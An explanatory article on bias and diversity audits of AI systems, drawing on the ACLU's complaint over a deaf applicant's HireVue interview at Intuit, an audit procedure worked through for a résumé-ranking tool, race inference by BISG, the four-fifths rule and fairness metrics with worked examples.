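# Bias and diversity audits of AI systems: testing before launch and accountability afterwards

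## What bias and diversity audits are

A bias audit uses stated criteria to check systematically whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system's results or errors differ between groups of people. It is meant to hold someone accountable for the findings. A diversity audit checks whether a system's data, testers, design and outputs cover the range of people it will affect. Both apply mainly to software that ranks, scores, recognises or depicts people, in fields such as hiring, lending, medicine and policing. New York City has required employers to audit automated hiring and promotion tools since 2023, and researchers, journalists and campaigners audit many systems that no law requires anyone to check.

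In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, filed a complaint over one such hiring tool. Its client, D.K., is a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked five tax seasons at Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she applied in 2024 for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit told her to record a video interview on a platform from the hiring-software company HireVue. The ACLU says the platform can transcribe a candidate's speech, have a second AI system interpret the text, and score the result against a list of job competencies. D.K. asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that she could switch on subtitles in the software, but she found no such option when the interview began and used her web browser's automatic captions instead. Intuit turned her down, and she later received a feedback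 email advising her to "practice active listening".

Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment, and Intuit said that it gives reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, the argument about automated scoring no longer applies, but the one about subtitles still does. So an auditor would first have to establish which system contributed to the decision and how it was configured.

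The next question is how often the speech recogniser mishears deaf speakers, compared with everyone else. The ACLU cites research in which several recognisers did ten times worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing speech and got half the words wrong on average, but that is evidence about the technology in general, not HireVue's product. Other questions are whether worse transcripts lead to lower scores and lower scores to fewer promotions, whether a deaf candidate can follow the interview, whether anyone deaf tried it before Intuit adopted it, and who has to act when somebody reports a fault. D.K. had raised her concern about HireVue with the chair of Intuit's accessibility team the year before, and she says she never heard of any change.

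### What makes a check an audit

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, complain that the word "audit" has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, needed a stricter definition because they were sorting 341 academic audits as well as the work of journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. They define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implied aim.

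In that definition, "independent" means that the auditors are separate from the team that built the system, though they may work for the same developer. The target has to be a particular thing, preferably a product in use, but auditors who cannot get access to a product sometimes examine a stand-in. For example, one audit of the exam-monitoring software Proctorio examined OpenCV, the open-source code beneath it. The expectations may be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign when it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. The accountability condition excludes many academic papers on fairness, because they measure something in the abstract and nobody is expected to answer for the result.

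*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, such as a regulator, a manager or the public. The forum can demand information, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction, and Kun holds that there is no accountability without the sanction. By this test, D.K.'s warning to the accessibility team provided information but involved no forum that could impose a sanction.

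A test is only a measurement, though it is easy to confuse with an audit. HireVue's engineers, for example, could measure how often a speech recogniser gets deaf speakers' words wrong and do nothing with the result. That result becomes part of an audit when someone outside the engineering team compares it with a stated limit and the company has to answer for the gap.

An impact assessment covers a system's wider effects, and an assessor can write one before any results exist. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) distinguishes risk assessments, which consider possible harms before launch, from impact evaluations, which examine effects on people afterwards. It treats bias audits, which have a single narrow target, as separate from both.

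Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. An audit may lead to certification, but the standard may have little to do with outcomes. In June 2025 Workday (2025), a large supplier of personnel software, announced its certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how the company governs its AI. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over 40, had sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims, which allows the case to continue but does not prove Mobley right. The certificate is weak evidence for either side, because his claim depends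 on what happened to applicants, and a governance review does not count applicants by group.

### Bias, protected groups and kinds of harm

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups, or in how often it gets them wrong, that leaves some of them worse off. Some researchers also use the term for a news feed's political lean, which is a separate subject. A system can have a good average score and still be biased against some groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a credit model that maximises a lender's profit while refusing creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of denying loans to minority neighbourhoods. Deleting race from the data does not fix this, since other details can act as proxies for race.

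US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule shuts out one group more than another. A system can pass a check for disparate impact and still fail one for disparate treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel out and a check of the final rates alone would miss them.

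A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute on which the law forbids discrimination, and the list depends on the law. In *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, guidelines from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, Zowghi and da Rimini (2023) start from the attributes in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, such as race, sex, language, religion and political opinion. They add attributes from Australian federal law, such as age, disability, criminal record and immigrant status, and then the intersections of all these. The *independent bias audit* that the accounting firm PwC published in 2026 for its own hiring uses New York City's categories, which cover race or ethnicity, sex, and combinations of the two, but not disability. A tool could do well in an audit of that form even if nobody had checked how it handles deaf candidates, so the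 choice of groups largely determines what an audit can find.

The harms fall into roughly three kinds. The most familiar is unequal allocation of something people want or need, such as a job, a loan or medical care. The Australian government's guidance page *Human-centred values* describes algorithms that referred Black patients to high-risk care programmes less often than white patients with the same level of health.

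Another problem is unequal quality of service, where a product works worse for some people than for others. The same page mentions a cancer detector that was biased towards lighter skin because its developers had collected too narrow a set of images. Poor service can lead to unequal allocation. The ACLU alleges that Intuit had earlier used software to measure how closely D.K. followed her scripts on customer calls, that the software misheard her accent and wrongly reported departures from them, and that Intuit responded by taking her off the phone.

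The third kind is demeaning or missing portrayal. For example, an image generator may draw one ethnic group mostly as criminals, or a face-analysis product may have only two gender labels and leave out people who fit neither. An auditor has to judge what the output depicts, because there may be no decisions to count or selection rates to compare. This requires different methods and leaves more room for dispute.

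### What people mean by a diversity audit

"Diversity audit" has no official definition and can refer to at least four different checks, which the CSIRO guidelines bring together. In the guidelines, Zowghi and da Rimini define diversity as the representation of differences in people's attributes, and inclusion as actively involving the people who affect a system or are affected by it. They organise their advice under five pillars: humans, data, process, system and governance.

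One check covers who is represented in the data. The guidelines call for training data that represent the communities a system will affect, and mention a "diversity rating audit" that scores a dataset on a combination of age, gender and ethnicity. Another check covers who builds and tests the system. The guidelines recommend trial groups with different needs and abilities, and teams as varied as the affected population, but sensibly warn that no single employee should have to represent their whole community.

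Whether people can use the product is a separate question. The Australian Disability Network suggests that anyone buying an AI tool ask who will use it and whether they have spoken to those users, including people with disability. Asking this seriously at Intuit might have revealed the missing subtitles without any statistics. The fourth check, which looks at who appears in the outputs and how, overlaps with the portrayal harms above. For this check, the guidelines focus on labels and advise developers to ask what purpose a gender category serves before building one in.

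These checks can produce different results for the same system. A speech recogniser might be trained on a well-balanced set of voices and still be used in an interview that a deaf person cannot follow.

The terminology is not yet settled. Besides the "diversity rating audit" of datasets, Zowghi and da Rimini refer to "diversity and inclusion audits" carried out with universities and community bodies, and AIEOU's *AI for Inclusion* proposes "inclusion audits" for education. The CSIRO guidelines exclude bias from their scope because others have covered it in detail, although several of them include instructions for developers to look for it. A diversity audit that followed these guidelines would supplement a bias audit but could not replace it.

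There is also no agreed tool for these audits. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2025), in *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity*, found no existing tool for assessing how inclusive an AI system is. They built a bank of 253 questions from the CSIRO guidelines, a literature review and an earlier question bank on responsible AI, with GPT-4o drafting some of the questions. CSIRO's *A Question Bank to Assess Inclusive AI* (2026) lists 92 questions on process, 57 on humans, 53 on data, 28 on governance and 23 on the system itself. Because fewer than one in ten questions are about the system, a developer could give good answers to most of the rest while the product still failed some of its users. Shams and colleagues tested the bank on 70 AI-generated personas representing people in AI-related jobs. This can suggest whether the questions seem relevant to such roles, but not whether answering them uncovers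 exclusion in a real product.

### Who audits, and when

In an internal audit, the developer's own staff examine the system. In a contracted audit, the developer or its customer pays an outside firm to do it. In an independent audit, the auditor has no contract with either. Labels vary between authors. Birhane and colleagues count hired firms as "internal", while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls them "external" and keeps "third-party" for auditors whom the organisation has not hired. Companies also describe contracted audits as "independent". PwC itself hired the auditor for its "independent" bias audit, and Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* uses the heading "independent analysis" for work that the firm Secretariat did at Workday's request. How much the contract matters depends on how it affects the auditor's incentives and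 access.

Auditors can work before launch, during a restricted release, or once a system is in wide use. Before launch they can still prevent harm, but they have to guess at the conditions of use. Zowghi and da Rimini give the example of a medical system trained on data from large city hospitals, which may not work as intended in a small rural hospital where the staff have different training and enter data differently.

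A system's settings may also differ between an audit and actual use. Vecchione and colleagues describe the ACLU's test of Amazon's face-recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80% instead of the 99% the company recommended for public safety work. But a test at 99% would perhaps not have reflected the way many customers were using the product.

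After launch, the system has real users in real settings, and people like D.K. know where it goes wrong, but some of them have already been harmed by then.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The method comes from campaigns against racial discrimination in the United States. Vecchione and colleagues relate that in the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups worked with researchers to survey race relations in their own communities. There were no civil-rights statutes yet, so these groups relied mainly on information to press for change. By the 1970s the statutes were in place, and the federal housing department sponsored large-scale tests of whether landlords and sellers obeyed them. In the classic design, two testers who are alike in everything but one attribute, such as race, approach the same landlord. One pair proves little, since the landlord may just be having a bad day, but a consistent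 gap across many pairs is hard to attribute to chance.

Matched testers still differ in ways a researcher cannot see, and sending them out is slow, so researchers moved towards correspondence studies, which use fictitious written applications. In the best-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four résumés to each of more than 1,300 employers' newspaper job advertisements, varying the names to signal race. Employers called back the apparently Black applicants markedly less often.

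In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the approach to algorithms. Some of their designs use "sock puppets", programs that pose as users and vary one trait at a time. Others inspect the code or collect data from volunteers. Many of today's algorithm audits compare recorded outcomes between groups instead of running experiments.

Residents organised the early surveys, partly because people trust findings they have gathered themselves. The later studies gave up this resident involvement to gain statistical control. CSIRO's advice to involve affected communities in design and testing has a precedent in those early surveys.

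Audits of AI systems also share the narrow scope of earlier discrimination tests. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of them followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback. An audit of an automated score also misses later discrimination, because a manager can still choose unfairly from a fair shortlist. In D.K.'s case, an audit of only the HireVue interview would have missed the script-monitoring software. The ACLU suggests that low marks from that software may also have counted against her.

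## How an audit is carried out before launch

An internal audit has to keep pace with a product that engineers are still building. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for this, adapted from auditing in aerospace, medical devices and finance. They divide the audit into five stages and specify documents for each, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

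| Stage | Main documents | Who prepares them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements; statement of ethical principles | Product team |
| | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | Auditors |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved; interview findings; first list of possible failures | Auditors, with help from the product team |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required records | Auditors |
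| | Model cards and datasheets | Product team |
| Testing | Test results; chart of ethical risks | Auditors |
| Reflection | Plan for fixing problems | Auditors and engineers together |
| | Summary report, based on a file of all the earlier records | Auditors |

Raji and colleagues say who should prepare most of these documents but not who should sign them, so a company that adopts the procedure has to decide for itself whose signature is required to release the product.

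An invented example shows how the stages work. A software company plans to sell a résumé-ranking tool to employers across the United States. For each vacancy, the tool scores the applications and lists them for a recruiter, highest scores first.

### Scoping and mapping

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the tool is for and whom it will affect. The product team's requirements might describe a tool for ranking applicants for office jobs. If the sales team also plans to offer it for warehouse jobs, the auditors need to know now. Shea Brown, chief executive of BABL AI, a firm that sells audits of hiring software, warns in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (2026) that a tool for hourly warehouse hiring behaves differently from one for professional roles.

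The auditors then write the ethical review of who is likely to be affected and how. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because engineers may not notice their own assumptions. In the social impact assessment, the auditors judge how severe the harms could be. The people affected by the résumé tool include applicants ranked too low for a recruiter ever to read their applications. The launch should stop here if the company cannot describe a use specific enough to test, or if customers intend to reject people automatically based on a score that the team designed only to set the order in which recruiters read applications.

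Raji and colleagues leave open which products need a full audit. US lenders have faced that question for decades. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how financial institutions test for discrimination. Many described sorting models by risk first, then testing most thoroughly the ones whose outputs directly affect a consumer. By that standard, a résumé ranker would get the most thorough testing.

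During the mapping stage, which involves no testing, the auditors interview the people who build the product, find out who controls each part, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing and ranking the ways a design could fail. Past failures are a good place to start the analysis. For example, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

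Interviews may reveal less obvious problems. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, all of BABL AI, 2024) describes a hypothetical hiring tool that spreads candidates over several pages, so that recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first. If the résumé tool works like this, auditors should count a place on the first page as the favourable outcome, whatever the candidate's score. The launch should stop at this stage if the engineers trained the tool to imitate past hiring decisions and nobody knows how employers made them, or if no one with power over the product will take responsibility for a serious risk.

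### Collecting the records

Next, the auditors gather the product team's records, which may include model cards and datasheets, and compare them with a checklist. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended use, how its makers built it and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet describes a dataset, including where the data came from and how the dataset's makers collected them.

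Raji and colleagues imagine an audit of a smile detector to show what a datasheet can reveal about CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The gender labels look fairly balanced, at 58% female, but 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. An auditor who looked only at gender would not know to test the detector on older faces.

For the résumé tool, the datasheet should list the employers, jobs and years that the training résumés came from. The model card should identify the exact version being tested. If records are missing, the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so, though people may by then have forgotten why they made a choice. The launch should wait if nobody can say where the résumés came from or which version customers will receive.

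Companies seem to have become better at documenting their models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies of these practices. Researchers who looked between 2018 and 2022 often found no such documentation. More recent studies describe staff assigned to this work, and for some of them good documentation counts towards their performance targets. But practitioners still report struggling to keep documents up to date when models change quickly, and say it is unclear whose job this is.

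### Finding out who belongs to which group

To compare groups, auditors need to know who belongs to each, but résumés rarely include this information. Brown says the vendors who approach BABL AI usually have little or no demographic data.

The best demographic labels come from applicants themselves. Some employers already collect them and can share them with the vendor, or the vendor can ask applicants for permission to use their data in bias tests. ABA Journal's *Beyond the Hype*, a column by practitioners, describes clients who asked selected users for the information and explained why they needed it. The main error comes from people who decline to answer. If those who expect discrimination decline more often, the audit will under-represent the applicants whose data matters most. Lam and colleagues' criteria require the company to disclose how many candidates' race or gender it does not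 know, so readers can at least see how much data is missing.

Auditors can also infer race from names and addresses. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where each group lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of that product over all races

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White. Suppose also that the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 3 in 10,000 of its White residents. The formula then gives a 25% chance that the applicant is Black. An auditor who puts everyone in their most likely group would label 100 such applicants White, although about 25 of them would be Black.

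Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of the method that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. About 81% of the labels were correct, but the method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters (almost a third) as White. More than a fifth of the people it labelled Black had reported that they were White.

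Such mixing tends to shrink a measured gap, because each labelled group includes members of the other, but other errors can widen it. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car-insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters faced prices about $2.70 a month higher than White voters. Mixing alone would have reduced the measured gap to about $1.70, but with inferred race it was about $3.40. Labelling errors were larger in neighbourhoods where one race predominates, and prices also varied between neighbourhoods, so the errors were related to the prices. The same could happen with a résumé score that depends on local schools or employers, and the auditors would not know whether the measured gap was too large or too small. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business lending in which errors of this kind distorted measured approval gaps by up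 to 43%.

BISG has further weaknesses for a hiring tool. The census tables include only names that occur at least 100 times, so according to *ℓBISG* (2026), the method relies on the address alone for people with rarer names. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a study of LinkedIn's members, notes that estimates are reportedly worse for younger people and cover only six broad categories. BISG also can't identify deaf people, because surnames don't indicate deafness. Auditors can reduce the error by keeping the probabilities instead of assigning each person to one group, as *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) recommends, and by accounting for the remaining uncertainty in the results.

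A company can also buy labels from data brokers or obtain a test panel, a set of applications from people whose groups it knows. The brokers' labels may be guesses, and panel members did not apply for the job, so their résumés may differ from the ones the tool will receive. Alternatively, auditors can make their own test data. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposes running correspondence studies on language models, as earlier researchers did on employers. The auditors know each fictitious applicant's group because they chose the name that signals it. But this measures how the tool responds to a name, and real applicants from different groups also differ in their schools, jobs and career gaps.

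If the company cannot get usable labels for a group it identified during scoping, the system remains untested for that group. The company should then delay the launch until it has other evidence about the group, such as trials with its members.

### Tests and pass marks

The auditors should decide which results would count as a failure before they see any. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal the results must be, but only when they discuss the plan for fixing problems, which comes after the tests. That seems too late, because by then everyone knows which answer would delay the launch.

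In lending, which has no agreed number, firms nearly always decided case by case how much model performance to give up for a smaller gap between groups, according to Black and colleagues' interviewees. One recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in a standard performance measure was meaningful. Another asked why firms would let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but would not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

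For the résumé tool, the auditors would first use impact ratios to compare how often each group reaches the first page. If they have evidence of who was qualified, they would also compare how often the tool ranks qualified people in each group too low. Then they would submit the same résumés under different names. Raji and colleagues add adversarial testing, in which auditors look for inputs that make the system fail. The auditors might try résumés with career breaks, foreign degrees or unusual layouts.

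Auditors also need to test whether the tool can do its job, because a tool that ranked people at random would give every group the same chance of reaching the first page. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an audit of publicly available generative AI systems that rated résumés. Some had a limited ability to tell relevant experience from irrelevant, and repeated ratings were unstable. The launch should stop if the résumé tool misses any of its targets, including those for competence and stability.

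Lam and colleagues' criteria require a company to list every setting that users can change, explain whether it affects who is selected, and disclose the values used in the analysis. If employers can set a minimum score, the auditors should test the scores that employers are likely to choose. Otherwise, they may face a dispute like the one between the ACLU and Amazon over face-recognition thresholds.

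Many teams do not work this systematically. The 22 practitioners interviewed for *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found definitions of fairness hard to interpret and apply, and lacked tools that suited their work. Deng and colleagues found signs of improvement in their review of 161 studies. In early studies, developers often tested for fairness only after a public incident or because one employee pushed for it, while many practitioners in studies published after 2023 describe established in-house procedures. But most of the studies rely on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. They are therefore good evidence that practitioners report more testing, but much weaker evidence that the testing catches more bias.

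### Launch, fix or drop

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and pass marks, and the company decides what to do. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two invented products. They would let a smile detector go ahead after changes such as retraining it on more varied faces and having users opt in. A tool for screening reports of child abuse is a harder case because a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger, and they accept that the company might cancel it.

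Suppose the résumé tool fails only one test, because too few Black applicants reach the first page. The engineers could look for a version that ranks people about as well with a smaller gap. Most lenders in Black and colleagues' study do this by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. After any change, the auditors have to repeat all the tests, since a fix for one group can harm another. If no version passes, the company should drop the tool.

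The auditors and engineers write down which problems they will fix, and the auditors summarise the process in a report. The records behind the report should be detailed enough for a later reader to reconstruct the key decisions. For the résumé tool, they should cover the rejected versions as well as the one the company released.

### What a contracted auditor sees

BABL AI has described how it conducts contracted audits, though its accounts also advertise its services. Brown describes four steps: agreeing the scope and standard with the client, designing procedures around the most likely problems, carrying them out, and issuing a formal report. Most engagements take five to eight weeks.

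In what Brown calls an attestation engagement, BABL AI checks the results that a client reports from testing its own system. According to BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the British government's website, the client uploads documents to a portal. The auditors read them, interview employees, watch selected parts of the analysis and inspect samples of the test data and results. They then give an opinion of "Pass", "Minor Remediations" or "Fail".

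This procedure does not require any connection to the client's technical systems, so the auditors of the résumé tool might never test it on a résumé of their own. They also would not see test data outside their samples or results that the company had left out. BABL AI admits that companies can "lie, hide problems, or modify testing results in ways we can't detect". In a direct engagement, BABL AI does the measuring itself, which Brown calls more thorough. It still needs the client's cooperation, because an auditor who creates test data must at least be able to submit it to the system, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out.

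Lam and colleagues see an advantage in having auditors check the client's tests instead of running new ones, because auditors may not be able to judge their own testing impartially. They concede, though, that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. I think this concession matters more for a résumé tool, since a second auditor could review the first one's tests, whereas a vendor that does its own testing can hide results from any auditor.

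Whether a system passes also depends on the audit's criteria. The criteria Lam and colleagues published for New York's law require a named person or committee to be responsible for bias, with real influence over changes to the product, as well as a recent risk assessment and statistical results for each group. But if a group's impact ratio is below 0.8, the company only has to justify that group's disadvantage. The résumé tool could therefore pass with a ratio of 0.7 if the explanation satisfied the auditor, but fail if nobody was responsible for bias.

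Before an audit, BABL AI also questions prospective clients to see whether they have done enough testing, and guides those who have not. This probably improves the testing, but it also means the weakest cases may never receive an audit opinion, so we could learn little about hiring tools in general from a high pass rate among its clients.

### Where the process breaks

Testing often comes too late to influence the design. Many lenders keep the people who build a model apart from those who test it for bias, because they fear that using racial data in development would count as discrimination. Some builders may not see the test results. One engineer told Black and colleagues that after a bad result, the builders would hear only that they had to change the model, not how to change it. Some firms are loosening this separation. One gives its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but limits how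 often they can run it, so that they cannot work out the demographic data by trial and error.

The version that customers use may also differ from the one that passed. Under Lam and colleagues' criteria, the analysis must be less than a year old or made after the last major update, though an older one can qualify if the company justifies it. A résumé tool could go through many small updates in that time, and each employer could choose its own settings. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* notes that outsiders' audits of commercial systems are almost always built by hand and run once. A company can guard against untested changes by repeating the tests before each release, which is easier if it has kept the test data and the pass marks.

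A company may be free to ignore what the auditors find. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and the procedure they describe gives the auditors no veto. New York's law requires an audit of a hiring tool but, as Lam and colleagues point out, does not require the tool to pass. Even at lenders, where regulators examine the testing, the fairness team only advises. An engineer told Black and colleagues that company policy allowed an executive to reject a less discriminatory model as not worth its cost, launch the original and accept the legal risk.

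## Measuring differences between groups

The auditors of the résumé-ranking tool plan to compare selection rates, count the tool's mistakes about who is qualified, and swap the names on résumés. These methods often give contradictory results for the same tool. Some contradictions come from small samples or careless counting, but others arise because different ideas of fairness conflict mathematically.

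### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants reach the first page, the rates are 50% and 30%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.6.

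The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the guidelines in 1978, and the EEOC is now withdrawing them. Under the text in EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. Even when a procedure has a clear adverse impact, the employer can defend it with evidence that it picks people who do the job well.

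The impact ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment at about 3.2 percentage points. Employers called back roughly 6.5% of the apparently Black applicants, so the ratio was about 0.67. If they had called back 90% of White applicants and 86.8% of Black applicants, the same gap would have given a ratio of 0.96. The result also depends on whether auditors count selections or rejections. A tool that recommends 98% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects women five times as often. Auditors should therefore report the selection rates and the number of people each rate is based on, as well as the ratio.

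### Could the gap be chance?

Suppose an employer tries the tool on 20 people, and it recommends 5 of 10 White applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.6 again, but if the tool had recommended one more Black applicant, the ratio would have been 0.8. Auditors commonly use a two-sample z-test to judge whether chance could explain a gap:

z = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

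Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and r is the overall selection rate. The denominator estimates how large a gap chance would typically produce if the tool treated both groups alike. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, the gap is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96 or below −1.96.

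For the 20 applicants, r is 0.4, the denominator is about 0.22, and z is about 0.9, which is far from significant. The z-test is rough for groups this small, but an exact calculation supports the same conclusion. If someone picked 8 of these 20 people at random, the groups' selection rates would differ by at least this much about 65% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, z would be about 9.1, and chance would not be a reasonable explanation for the difference.

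The four-fifths rule on its own produces many false alarms in small samples. If a tool gives every applicant the same 50% chance of selection, the impact ratio will still fall below 0.8 about 56% of the time with 10 applicants in each of two groups, and roughly 10% of the time with 100 in each. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* also finds that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination.

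In a large sample, the ratio can look acceptable even when the gap is statistically significant. If the tool recommends 50% of 10,000 White applicants and 45% of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.9, but z is about 7.1, and 500 more Black applicants would have reached the first page at the White rate. Statistical significance doesn't measure how important a gap is, because with enough applicants even a trivial gap becomes significant. A small z doesn't show that a tool is fair either, since the trial with 20 applicants has too little data to distinguish a fair tool from a very unfair one.

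### How pooling hides a gap

A vendor with many customers can get a large sample by adding their applicants together, but the total may hide what happens in each job. Suppose the résumé tool ranks applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 640 of 800 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.88 |
| Job B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.50 |
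| Both jobs | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 0.89 |

In the pooled figures, no ratio is below 0.8, and Black applicants do better than White ones. In job B, however, the tool recommends Black applicants half as often as White ones, with a z of about 7.6. This difference doesn't appear in the pooled figures because most of the Black applicants applied for job A, where the tool recommends 78% of all applicants, compared with 54% in job B. A z-test on the pooled data gives a significant z of about 3.8 in favour of Black applicants, which might lead the auditors to look for a bias against White ones.

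The EEOC text avoids this mistake by judging the selection process for each job. But agencies do not usually expect an employer to examine the separate steps if the whole process shows no adverse impact, so a résumé tool that rejected Black applicants at a higher rate could go unnoticed if interviewers later offset the disparity.

Splitting the data also shrinks the samples. If job B had attracted a twentieth as many applicants, the tool would have recommended 3 of 10 Black applicants and 24 of 40 White ones. The ratio would still be 0.5, but z would fall to 1.7 and the auditors could not rule out chance. To enlarge the sample, they could collect more applications for the same job or look at the same job at several employers, but they should not add applicants for a different job.

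### Counting the tool's mistakes

Selection rates do not show whether the tool picked the right people. To find that out, the auditors need to know who was qualified, perhaps from managers' later ratings of the people they hired. This is hard to get, because employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed, and the ratings may themselves be biased. If the auditors do have a trustworthy record, they can calculate several error-based measures for each group:

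- The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of qualified people whom the tool recommends. Researchers call it equal opportunity when this rate is the same for every group.
- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom the tool recommends. Equalized odds means that both this rate and the true positive rate are the same for every group.
- **Precision**, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of recommended people who are qualified.
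- **Calibration** concerns the score before anyone applies a cut-off. If the tool gives a set of applicants a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% of them should be qualified, whichever group they belong to.

An imperfect tool cannot make all of these equal when groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its N members who are qualified. The tool correctly recommends TPR × p × N people and wrongly recommends FPR × (1 − p) × N people. Precision is the number of correct recommendations divided by all recommendations, so

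wrong recommendations = correct recommendations × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Putting in the two expressions gives

FPR × (1 − p) × N = TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by (1 − p) × N leaves

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, everything on the right is equal except p/(1 − p). Their false positive rates must then differ whenever their base rates do. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a tool with a true positive rate of 60% and a precision of 75% for both:

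| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and recommended | 300 | 180 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 100 | 60 |
| All recommended | 400 | 240 |
| Precision | 300 of 400 (75%) | 180 of 240 (75%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 of 700 (8.6%) |

An unqualified applicant from the group with the higher base rate is more than twice as likely to be on the first page as one from the other group. The tool also fails the four-fifths rule, since selection rates of 40% and 24% give an impact ratio of 0.6. When both groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the impact ratio always equals the ratio of their base rates, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5.

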